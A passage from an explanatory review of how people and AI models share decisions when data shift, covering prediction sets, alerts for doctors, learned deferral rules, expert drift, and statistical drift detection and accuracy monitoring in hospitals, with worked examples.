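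| Distorted and hard, longer sets | 10% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets did best on distorted photographs overall, but their advantage came entirely from the hard ones. On distorted photographs that the AI labelled correctly, people shown prediction sets scored 79.5%, compared with 85.7% for those shown the top-ten list and 89.6% for those shown the top answer. A single answer is the most useful display when the AI is right but can be worse than no AI when it is wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which distorted images the AI will get right.

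Even on the hard photographs, the prediction sets were clearly better than no AI only when they were relatively short, and those still averaged 30 labels. The longer sets averaged 91 labels, and people who used them did about as well as people without AI. Oddly, people without AI did much better on the photographs with longer sets. Each group contained only ten photographs, so a few that happened to be easy for people could explain this.

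The test conditions also favored prediction sets, because the sets contained the correct label for 90% of the hard distorted photographs in the experiment. This coverage was mostly lower on the full collections of distorted photographs. The results therefore don't show how well people would do if the correct label were missing more often. Even with 90% coverage, people chose the correct label only about half the time.

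Which display works better also depends on how many of the photographs are distorted. Going by the averages in the table, prediction sets beat the top-ten list only if more than about 43% are distorted, and in the experiment 75% were. In a hospital where one image in ten is unfamiliar, the top-ten list would do slightly better, although differences of 3 or 4 points may be due to chance.

Prediction sets can still be useful on ordinary cases. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists with the same coverage guarantee. Their comparison isolates the benefit of letting the length vary, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared displays that also differed in coverage and in whether they showed confidence.

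Long prediction sets are probably harder to use. On ordinary photographs that were hard for the AI, people with prediction sets scored 74.2% when the sets averaged eight labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 52. Some of this gap may be because photographs with longer sets are harder to label anyway. But when people with prediction sets chose a wrong label, their set had included the correct one 60% of the time.

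Some systems let people choose only from the prediction set. Straitouri and Rodriguez, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, found that this tends to make people more accurate when the model is well calibrated. But if a shift reduces coverage to 72%, the correct answer will be missing from 28% of the sets, so at least 28% of the answers will be wrong, whatever the person knows.

Participants also overestimated how much the displays helped them. Those with prediction sets would have paid an average of $1.78 to use them for another 16 photographs, although the sets had raised average earnings by only about $0.98. People overvalued the other two AI displays by similar amounts, so what people would pay for a display is a poor guide to how much it helps them.

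### Alerts for doctors

Most evidence on how doctors respond to warnings about unfamiliar images concerns what they say they want. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists and four other physicians to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays with a mock-up of an AI assistant. Each doctor judged 24 images, about a third of which came with an alert.

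One alert appeared on images that looked like children's X-rays, which can cause problems for a model trained on adults. Other alerts marked very high confidence, very low confidence, or a heat map that highlighted areas outside the lungs. (The heat map was meant to show which parts of the image had influenced the AI.)

All four non-radiologists wanted the alert for unfamiliar images, but only one radiologist did. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so have more use for a warning. Four of the eight doctors said the alert led them to disregard the AI's answer. One doctor found it "more of a nuisance than anything", and another thought the AI's confidence already gave them all the information they needed. But confidence often doesn't fall on unfamiliar images, so it can't reliably replace the alert.

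A more detailed version of the alert showed typical images from the training data, much as Liu and colleagues had suggested for future interfaces. The doctors mostly found it unhelpful, though some thought it might help junior doctors or people looking for rarer diseases.

Radensky and colleagues also cite an experiment by Suresh and colleagues that gave people information about a model's training data. On abnormal images, people followed less of the model's wrong advice but were no more accurate. This can happen if they also reject more correct advice or replace one wrong answer with another.

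In a second study, Radensky and colleagues measured accuracy, but only for the two confidence alerts. They gave 33 radiologists nine X-rays with alerts and nine without. Each set included two high-confidence and two low-confidence AI answers, and the AI was right on one of each pair. The radiologists rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the AI's answer. The alerts did not significantly change how far these ratings moved towards the correct answer, whether the AI was right or wrong.

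The alerts had little chance to help. On average, the radiologists had given the correct answer for seven of the eight images with unusually high or low confidence before they saw the AI's advice. The researchers had used only images whose diagnosis at least five experts agreed on, and these were probably easier than most. The screen also showed the AI's confidence as a number, so an alert next to "51%" added little information. With only 33 people in the study, a small benefit could also easily have gone undetected.

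The radiologists were no more eager to use the assistant with alerts than the one without. But the study did not test whether a warning about an unfamiliar image improves a diagnosis, which matters more to a hospital.

### Confidence shown for every case

Many systems show a confidence level with every answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. If a model is wrongly confident on an unfamiliar case, showing that confidence may therefore lead people to put in less effort when they need to check its answer.

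However, people in the same experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. This may help explain why Vodrahalli and colleagues found, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), that showing an AI as more confident than it really is can improve joint performance. If people undervalue good advice, exaggerated confidence can bring them closer to giving it the right weight. But on unfamiliar cases the AI's confidence is often already too high, and raising it further would make wrong advice more persuasive.

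*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence displays on categories that a model had never learned. The 130 participants supervised a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, they had 18 seconds to correct any mistakes in a set of 15 labelled pictures. Five labels were wrong each time, and all five had yellow borders to mark low confidence, while the correct labels had green borders.

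The mistakes were all on pictures of cats and dogs for one group, and all on squirrels and other small mammals, for which the model had no label, for the other. People corrected an average of 4.57 of the five mistakes on cats and dogs and 4.25 on the other animals. They were slightly faster on the other animals, at 9.1 seconds compared with 9.6.

People who saw the unfamiliar animals also reported a better understanding of how the model worked, averaging 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85. This makes sense, since it is easy to see why a model that knows only cats and dogs would fail on a squirrel. Yet they corrected slightly fewer mistakes. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent, but note that the difference is small and could be spurious.

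Every group saw coloured borders, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the borders helped. Harris and colleagues cite an unpublished study from their own group in which people did better and decided faster with a model that showed low confidence on doubtful cases than with one that always showed high confidence.

The borders were perfectly accurate, so people could have skipped checking the pictures with green borders. Many checked them anyway, and one complained that this defeated the purpose of having the model. But checking was reasonable, because after five rounds nobody could be sure that a green border always meant a correct label.

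### How accurate does a warning have to be?

A warning can do harm when it appears on a familiar case and makes the person ignore good advice. In the earlier worked example, the AI's advice made the person more accurate on familiar cases but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a warning makes this person ignore the AI completely. The warning raises their chance of being right by 4.75 percentage points on an unfamiliar case and lowers it by 9.5 points on a familiar one. Warnings therefore improve decisions overall only if more than two-thirds of them appear on unfamiliar cases. If the person ignores the AI on only half of the cases with warnings, the gain and the loss both halve, so the two-thirds threshold stays the same.

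The X-ray detector with a 5% false-positive rate would fall far short of this, because only about 28% of its flags were correct. Its 190 correct flags would lead to about nine more correct decisions, while its 490 false alarms would lead to about 47 fewer. This calculation assumes that people respond to a warning only by trusting the AI less. If they also looked more carefully at the case, warnings could help even with many false alarms, but each warning would take more of their time.

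The more encouraging experiments mostly avoided this problem. The warnings that DiSorbo and colleagues tested followed directly from the input values, and the lists that Zhang and colleagues showed still contained most of the correct answers. A hospital that relies on an ordinary OOD detector will probably get worse results.

People may also respond differently after seeing warnings for months. Doctors who get many false alarms could learn to dismiss every warning, a problem known as alert fatigue. Radensky and colleagues did not follow the doctors in their study over time, so they could not measure this.

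Extra information takes time to read, even in a short session. Three of the doctors said that at least one alert had slowed them down. Too much detail can also hide the information that matters. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) suggests that people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at noticing its unreasonable predictions partly because the detail overwhelmed them. The difference between them and people who couldn't see the inner workings nearly disappeared in an experiment where people made their own estimate first and could still see it when giving their final answer.

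Even a perfectly accurate warning that a case is unfamiliar to the AI helps little if the person has no better way to decide. In the pretrial task that Liu and colleagues studied, people alone did about as well as the AI on young defendants, so a warning that made them ignore the AI would barely have improved their decisions. On short biographies, the AI was more accurate than people even when the cases were unfamiliar to it, so ignoring it would have made their decisions worse.

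In an ordinary clinic, an alert might lead to a useful extra check, because doctors often have other information to consult. One physician in the first study by Radensky and colleagues said that if they disagreed with a high-confidence alert, they would look at the patient's history and earlier images. The radiologists in the second study had no such information, so an alert could only make them look at the same X-ray again.

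If an AI's answer is too unreliable to follow, the system could also leave it out. On the hard distorted photographs, people without AI did better than people who saw the AI's top answer. Radensky and colleagues asked six of the doctors in their study whether they would want a suggestion when the AI was less reliable than usual. Two said no, but the other four wanted one in at least some situations.

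## When should a case be handed to a person?

Under deferral, the AI decides every case it keeps, usually with nobody checking, so the choice of which cases to pass to a person matters a lot.

### The ideal rule

The ideal rule compares expected losses, meaning the average cost of the mistakes that the AI and the person would each make on cases like this one. It defers a case when

expected loss of the AI > expected loss of the person + cost of asking

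If every mistake costs 1 and asking costs c, the condition for a case x becomes

P(person is right | x) − P(AI is right | x) > c

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that total cost is lowest when the system defers only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of the person's time, measured as a share of the cost of a mistake. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of reading an X-ray correctly and a radiologist has an 85% chance, and the hospital values the radiologist's time at 5% of the cost of a mistake. The system should defer because the 15-point gap is larger than 5. If the AI had an 82% chance, the gap would be 3 points and the AI should keep the case, even though the radiologist would still be slightly more likely to get it right.

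Some mistakes are usually more harmful than others, and this can reverse the decision about who should handle a case. Suppose a missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 10, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and the patient has a 6% chance of pneumonia. The AI's best answer is "no pneumonia", which is right 94% of the time but has an expected loss of 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. A radiologist who is right about 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones has an expected loss of 0.06 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.94 × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.15. Even if consulting the radiologist adds a loss of 0.20, the hospital should defer to the radiologist, who is more likely to be wrong overall but much less likely to miss the disease.

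The penalty for asking a person, c, can also represent limited staff. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, capping the share of deferred cases is equivalent to choosing some value of c. A hospital that can handle only 50 deferred cases a day would raise c until the system deferred only the 50 cases where its doctors help most.

### Thresholds and learned rules

Nobody knows these probabilities for a single case, so real systems approximate the rule. The simplest approximation defers whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold such as 80%. It needs no data on people, but it doesn't account for how well they would do. Suppose the AI is 60% confident about two images, and a radiologist would be right 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other, which is too dark to read. An 80% threshold defers both, although only the first is worth the radiologist's time.

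Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold works as well as the ideal rule if the AI's chance of being right and its lead over the other decider always rise and fall together. This holds, for example, when the other decider is equally accurate on every case. (In their paper the other decider is a second model, but the argument is the same for a person.)

The main alternative is to learn the deferral rule from past cases that have both a correct answer y and a person's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the model one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary labels. Training then minimises a loss based on the softmax probabilities p:

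loss = −log p_y(x) − [m = y] · log p_defer(x)

Here [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes probability towards the correct label. The second pushes it towards "defer", but only on cases the person got right.

Let q be the person's chance of being right on a case. Mozannar and Sontag show that at the minimum of the training loss, each label's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the "defer" output equals q/(1 + q). If three diagnoses have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and q is 85%, the four outputs are 0.38, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.46. "Defer" is the highest, so the radiologist gets the case. Since all the outputs are divided by 1 + q, choosing the highest one is the same as following the ideal rule with c = 0.

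Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of an expert who is always right about one of two groups of cases, and a classifier too simple to fit both. Trained alone, the classifier would compromise and do badly on both groups, but training it with the deferral rule means it can leave the expert's group to the expert and concentrate on the other. They tested the method mostly with simulated experts, though for one set of photographs they built the expert from real people's labels.

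### How a shift breaks both

A confidence threshold sends an unfamiliar case to a person only if the model's confidence falls below it. If a model trained on chest X-rays gives a knee X-ray a 94% chance of pneumonia, any threshold below 94% will leave the case with the model.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) describes a related weakness of the learned rule. The program that decides who gets a case is a model trained on past cases, so its decisions are also less reliable on unfamiliar ones. In Mozannar and Sontag's design, "defer" is one more class, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks should apply to it. Far enough from the training data, nearly all the probability would go to one output, which could be "defer" or a disease, and the training data do not determine which.

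Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on AIROGS, a set of 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which show glaucoma. They tested two learned deferral methods and five methods that defer when a measure of the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They scored each method by balanced accuracy on the images the model kept, which is the average of its accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and its accuracy on eyes without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If a method defers well, balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more images.

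On familiar images, both learned methods did well at first, but one got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of images, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have got them right. Three of the uncertainty methods behaved as they should. A fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answers vary. It got steadily worse as it deferred more.

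Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels of blur or random noise, and describe the middle level in detail. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under noise, the learned method with the shortcut got worse at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images that the model would have classified correctly and keeping those the model got wrong. Only two uncertainty methods still worked as expected. One was SWAG, which draws several slightly different versions of the network and measures their disagreement. The other was a Bayesian neural network, but its uncertainty values were so small that setting a threshold would be impractical.

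A real shift hurt performance more than the simulated ones did. The table shows balanced accuracy without deferral on ordinary test images and on images from a camera that AIROGS did not include.

| Method | Familiar images | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.735 | 0.508 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.735 | 0.444 |
| SWAG | 0.766 | 0.461 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.674 | 0.541 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.766 | 0.552 |
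| Learned deferral, one stage | 0.746 | 0.548 |
| Learned deferral, two stages | 0.711 | 0.496 |

All seven models performed close to chance, but they failed in different ways. SWAG's model correctly identified 71% of the glaucoma cases but only 21% of the healthy eyes. The two-stage model recognised 99% of the healthy eyes and none of the glaucoma cases. Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these images because no model was accurate enough to be left to decide any cases itself.

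They conclude that uncertainty is a promising basis for deferral. That seems fair for SWAG, but less so for uncertainty methods in general, since dropout did worst of the five. The comparison also doesn't test the main appeal of learned deferral, which is that it can learn where a doctor would do better than the model. The training included no doctors' answers, so the learned methods could only learn where the model fails.

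### Sending unfamiliar cases to people

Gao and colleagues propose running an OOD detector before the learned rule. The detector sends the cases it flags to a person, and the learned rule divides the rest between people and the AI. After deployment, developers can tune the detector on a small set of new cases, because the AI may still do better than people on some of those it flags.

In a simulation with invented data, the detector made little difference when the shift was mild but raised the total reward by about 12% when it was severe. In another test, an AI trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs. With a small penalty for each human answer, the learned rule's reward was about 19,900, and adding the detector raised it to 43,100. The people in this test were simulated, and Gao and colleagues assumed that they read both kinds of digit equally well. That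 is plausible for digits, but it assumes that people do better than the AI on unfamiliar inputs, which a hospital would need to establish.

They also ran a test with recorded answers from five crowd workers, who had labelled sentences from biomedical journals. The researchers created the shift by dividing the sentences unevenly between training and testing. With 30% of the data used for training, the learned rule earned 327 points, fewer than the AI earned by never deferring (347) or people earned alone (425).

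After tuning on 150 of the new cases, the detector sent every case to people, so the score rose to 425, exactly what people earned alone. This was the right decision, but it amounts to switching the AI off, and a manager could have reached it without a detector by comparing the workers with the AI on the same 150 cases. The test gives no evidence that the detector can pick out which cases to hand to people when the AI is still useful for some of them.

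Which person gets the case also matters. The five workers' accuracy ranged from 64% to 93%. In a test without a shift, where human answers were free, a version that learned each worker's strengths raised the reward from 250 to 270 and never used the weakest worker. Based on the published accuracies, the best worker alone would have scored about 278, but one person can rarely take every case.

### Learning while in use

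Another fix is for the system to keep learning after deployment. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system receives cases one at a time, each with a list of the experts then available. It either answers or picks an expert, then receives feedback on whether that choice was right, but not on how the other experts would have done.

The system therefore has to make some choices at random, or it would never discover that an expert it has stopped using has improved. In the experiments, the share of random choices was the smaller of 1/2 and 10/√t, where t is the number of cases so far. After 10,000 cases, one choice in ten would still be random. This is acceptable for sorting news articles, the task tested, but a hospital could hardly let a program choose diagnoses at random. It might randomize only which qualified doctor sees a case.

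Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Under their assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per case shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). At that rate, halving the average takes eight times as many cases. The bound is useful over 100,000 articles but guarantees little for the first fifty patients after a new scanner arrives. And if every fixed strategy does badly after the shift, a system with low regret will still make bad decisions.

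The experts on the news articles were simulated. Each started out reliable on two of four topics, and in the hardest test they became reliable on different topics. The system kept choosing experts who were reliable on the topic at hand, and its accuracy rose. But it received feedback immediately, which would seldom happen in a hospital.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for any decision-maker whose overall distribution of answers differs from a reference distribution. If two decision-makers have the same average reward, the system selects the one closer to the reference. The penalty might expose a failing AI before anyone discovers its mistakes, for example if it suddenly finds glaucoma in most eyes. But it could also penalize a doctor who correctly reports that a disease has become more common, unless someone updates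 the reference.

### When the person changes

People's accuracy also varies, even when the cases stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites research by Alshabibi and colleagues on 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues call this expert drift and let the person's chance of being right depend on time. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of reading an image correctly, while the radiologist has an 85% chance at nine o'clock but only 75% at noon. The system should defer the image to the radiologist at nine and keep it at noon. Their model estimates the person's current accuracy from the time and whether their recent answers were right.

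The researchers tested the new method on small photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy was based on that of three real annotators. With the three experts, ordinary learned deferral was right on 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of images respectively, and the new method on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. The new method also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test they simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

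Most of the gain came from learning when each person tends to tire. Hiding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern, which is when a real department would need it.

The method assumes that the cases themselves do not shift, and it could do harm if they do. Suppose a new scanner produces images that are hard for everyone. The radiologist makes more mistakes, so the system treats her as tired and gives more cases to the AI, which may be doing even worse. Mou and colleagues also note that the system gets a person's results only on the cases it defers to them, so if it rarely defers, it cannot detect when they have recovered.

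### Fifty places a day

Any of these rules can send people more cases than they can handle. Suppose a department can take 50 deferred cases a day and normally gets 30. If a shift in the data raises that number to 200, then 150 cases each day wait or get a rushed decision.

If the cases wait, the backlog reaches 750 after five days. Even if referrals then return to 30 a day, staff can handle only 20 extra cases a day, so the backlog takes more than five weeks to clear. Some decisions cannot wait at all, such as those for the Waymo cars stuck in traffic during the San Francisco outage.

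If staff instead rush through all 200 cases, each gets a quarter of the usual time. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that people are right on 75% of unfamiliar cases at their normal pace and the AI on 55%. If staff take 50 cases at that pace and the AI decides the other 150, together they get 120 right. Rushing is therefore better only if staff are still right more than 60% of the time at four times the speed. The department would probably have to guess how accurate staff are when rushing, and the AI's accuracy would be no easier to measure in the first week of a data shift.

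The ideal rule would hand over the 50 cases where people have the largest advantage over the AI. This requires good estimates of how accurate people and the AI are on each case, and the shift has just made those estimates unreliable. It may be more practical to decide in advance how to handle the overflow, such as which kinds of case can safely wait and who can be called in to help.

### Are people better on the deferred cases?

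Deferring a case improves the decision only if the person does better on it than the AI would have, and in the studies so far this varies a great deal. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people did about as well as the AI on young defendants but worse on short biographies. People also did worse than the AI on the low-confidence questions in the study by Xu and colleagues. Deferring the biographies or those questions would therefore have lowered accuracy. In the test by Gao and colleagues, crowd workers were clearly better than the AI after the shift when the AI had little training data. When 70% of the data was used for training, their lead shrank, with the workers scoring 117.6 points and the AI 113.0.

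False alarms also send people cases that the AI handles well. In the worked example, handing over an unfamiliar case raises the chance of a correct decision from 55% to 75%, and handing over a familiar one lowers it from 90% to 80%. Deferral therefore helps if more than a third of the deferred cases are unfamiliar. This threshold is lower than the two-thirds needed for warnings, because on unfamiliar cases an AI working alone makes more errors than a person who can reject its advice. But the X-ray detector with a 5% false-positive rate would still fall below it. Its 190 correct flags would add 38 correct decisions, its 490 false alarms would remove 49, and staff would have 680 extra cases to read.

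Even the deferral tests that used real human answers took them from existing records, where people had labelled ordinary batches rather than a queue of the cases hardest for the system. People given such a queue could be more accurate, because they would know to be careful, or less accurate, because they would be tired and short of time.

A hospital can measure whether its own doctors do better than the AI on deferred cases. The system can record the AI's answer to each one without showing it to the doctors, and the hospital can then compare both answers with the eventual diagnosis. If the doctors were right on 75% of 200 deferred cases and the AI on 65%, and their errors were independent, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

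## How can a change in the inputs be detected after deployment?

Because an OOD detector scores one input at a time, it can miss drift. After deployment, a hospital can also compare a batch of recent cases with an earlier batch. Some methods use only the inputs and the model's outputs, while others also need the correct answers (labels), which cost more and arrive later.

### Comparing two batches

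A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference between two batches would be if both came from the same distribution. Images contain too many numbers for a direct comparison to work well, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first tried several ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers. The best method overall used the probabilities that the existing model assigns to its labels. A hospital already has these probabilities.

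For each label, let F_p(z) be the share of reference images to which the model gives a probability of z or less, and let F_q(z) be the same share among recent images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

The test converts Z into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. A model with K labels produces K p-values, and the monitor raises an alarm if the smallest is below α/K. Dividing by K keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below α.

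Suppose a model with ten labels gives 80% of reference images a pneumonia probability of 0.5 or less, but only 65% of recent ones. If this is the largest gap, Z is 0.15. With α at 5%, an alarm requires a Z of about 0.17 if each batch has 200 images and about 0.08 if each has 1,000, so this gap would trigger an alarm only with the larger batches.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in two collections of small images. On average, this method detected 47% of them from 100 recent images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. When a shift affected only one image in ten, it detected 25% with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. A hospital where one case in ten is unfamiliar could therefore go weeks without detecting the change.

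### Harmless and harmful changes

A detected shift may not affect accuracy. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and gave it photographs from the opposite side. The test correctly detected a difference, but the model was as accurate as before. The test also detected a harmless difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

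Under concept shift, accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there were vaccines, and would greatly overestimate the risk after widespread vaccination. If its predictions of death were correct for 60% of patients before vaccination and 20% afterwards, its accuracy on these patients would have fallen by 40 percentage points, even if their scans looked much the same. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* points out that changes in hospital procedure can have the same effect, because patients who arrive in a similar condition then have different outcomes than before.

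People can't reliably judge by eye which changes will harm a model's accuracy. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them, or moved them within the image. Moving the digits looks like the least harmful change, but it was the only one that consistently made the model much less accurate.

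According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers often rely on measures of input drift even though these correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. As a compromise, they can limit labelling by using the two-sample test to decide when to collect labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second model to distinguish recent images from old ones, then labelling the images it classifies as recent with the most confidence. In their tests, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, because the method selects the most unusual images, it may make a mild problem look serious.

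### Two studies of hospital records

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A two-sample test on the images and a model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, although the model's average AUC for 14 conditions hardly changed.

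Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor substitute for drift detection. The result could equally mean that the drift was harmless for those 14 conditions. But a hospital would still have had good reason to investigate the drift, because accuracy on those conditions cannot reveal mistakes about other diseases.

When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, the test detected a 40% increase with batches of 4,000 images, but its p-value never fell below 0.1 with batches of 500. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The test's sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients over 65 required a 30% increase.

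*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Comparing the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data revealed no shift, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

An upgraded blood test for heart damage caused no detectable shift at the two hospitals that adopted it. At another hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 after each change. Such changes in ordering habits are easy to overlook because the patients may be no different.

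Both studies tested their monitors on old records, so nobody had to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring in actual operation.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital would rather know how accurate its model is now than whether the images have changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence. The developer first takes familiar cases with known answers and finds the confidence threshold t for which the share of cases below t equals the model's error rate. For new cases without labels, the estimate is then

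estimated error rate = share of new cases with confidence below t

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of familiar cases, and 10% of its answers on those cases have a confidence below 72%. If 18% of this month's answers fall below that threshold, the model's estimated accuracy is 82%. The estimate is correct as long as the number of answers below the threshold matches the number of wrong answers, even if they aren't the same answers. Across a range of images and texts, Garg and colleagues found this estimate two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

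Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence works only if confidence falls roughly in step with accuracy. This method would have overestimated the accuracy of the satellite-image models that stayed confident under heavy cloud, when most of their answers were wrong.

A better formula cannot remove this kind of weakness. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if they also determine p(y|x), the relation between input and correct answer. Determining p(y|x) requires an assumption about how the data have shifted.

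The earlier cough example shows why. An illness affects 10% of a clinic's patients, and 90% of ill patients cough, compared with 10% of the others. A crude model that calls every coughing patient ill is right 90% of the time. One month, the share of patients who cough rises from 18% to 50%.

If the cause is an epidemic, half the patients are now ill, the illness causes the same symptoms as before, and the model is still right 90% of the time. If instead another clinic has started sending over all its coughing patients, a cough still means a 50% chance of illness, so the model is right about only half of the coughing patients and its overall accuracy is about 74%. The unlabelled data are identical in both situations, so telling them apart requires knowing about the other clinic or checking whether some of the patients are ill.

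*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks disagreement between models instead of changes in the inputs. Under certain assumptions about the shift, the monitor provably detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones.

### How many labels does a check need?

With labels, a hospital can measure accuracy directly. Let p₀ be the model's original accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy that the hospital wants to detect. The number of labelled cases it needs is about

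n = [(z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, z_α is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power), z_β is 0.84. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% therefore requires [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357)/0.05]², or about 250 cases. If an expert spends five minutes on each, that is about 21 hours of work. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% requires almost 1,500 cases.

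The calculation is slightly optimistic because it treats the original 90% as exactly known. It also covers all cases together. To check what share of sepsis patients a model catches, a hospital needs 250 patients with sepsis, which means following about 3,600 patients at Michigan's rate of 7%.

A large drop in accuracy on one type of case takes far fewer labels to detect than the resulting smaller drop in average accuracy. In the worked example, unfamiliar cases lower the AI's average accuracy by 3.5 points, which takes about 500 labels to detect. Detecting the fall from 90% to 55% on the unfamiliar cases takes 11 labels of those cases, or about 110 labels if the hospital labels cases at random and one in ten is unfamiliar.

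The hospital must know which types of cases to check. It could group cases by scanner, age, referring clinic or an OOD detector's flag. But if it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. Each test therefore needs a stricter significance level and more labels.

### Checking every week

Repeating a test also leads to false alarms. A hospital that tests a new batch at the 5% level every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model never gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that dividing the permitted error among all the checks makes the test much less sensitive.

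They use a sequential test instead, which lets the hospital look at the results after every case. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate, and ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate over the t cases since monitoring began. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, L_t remains valid when recomputed after every case. Under any kind of shift, if the average error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the hospital chooses.

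The guarantee makes the test cautious. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the estimate of the original error rate had a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 labelled cases. With the same margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a hospital that measured an error rate of 10% would get an alarm only after strong evidence that the rate was above 17.5%. The test would almost never detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

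Averaging over all cases since the start also delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. Even without any statistical uncertainty, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test at every case helps, but the guarantee is then that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ cases on average. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 cases requires a δ of 0.0001. Larger increases in error are detected sooner, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this for the expected delay of a related method.

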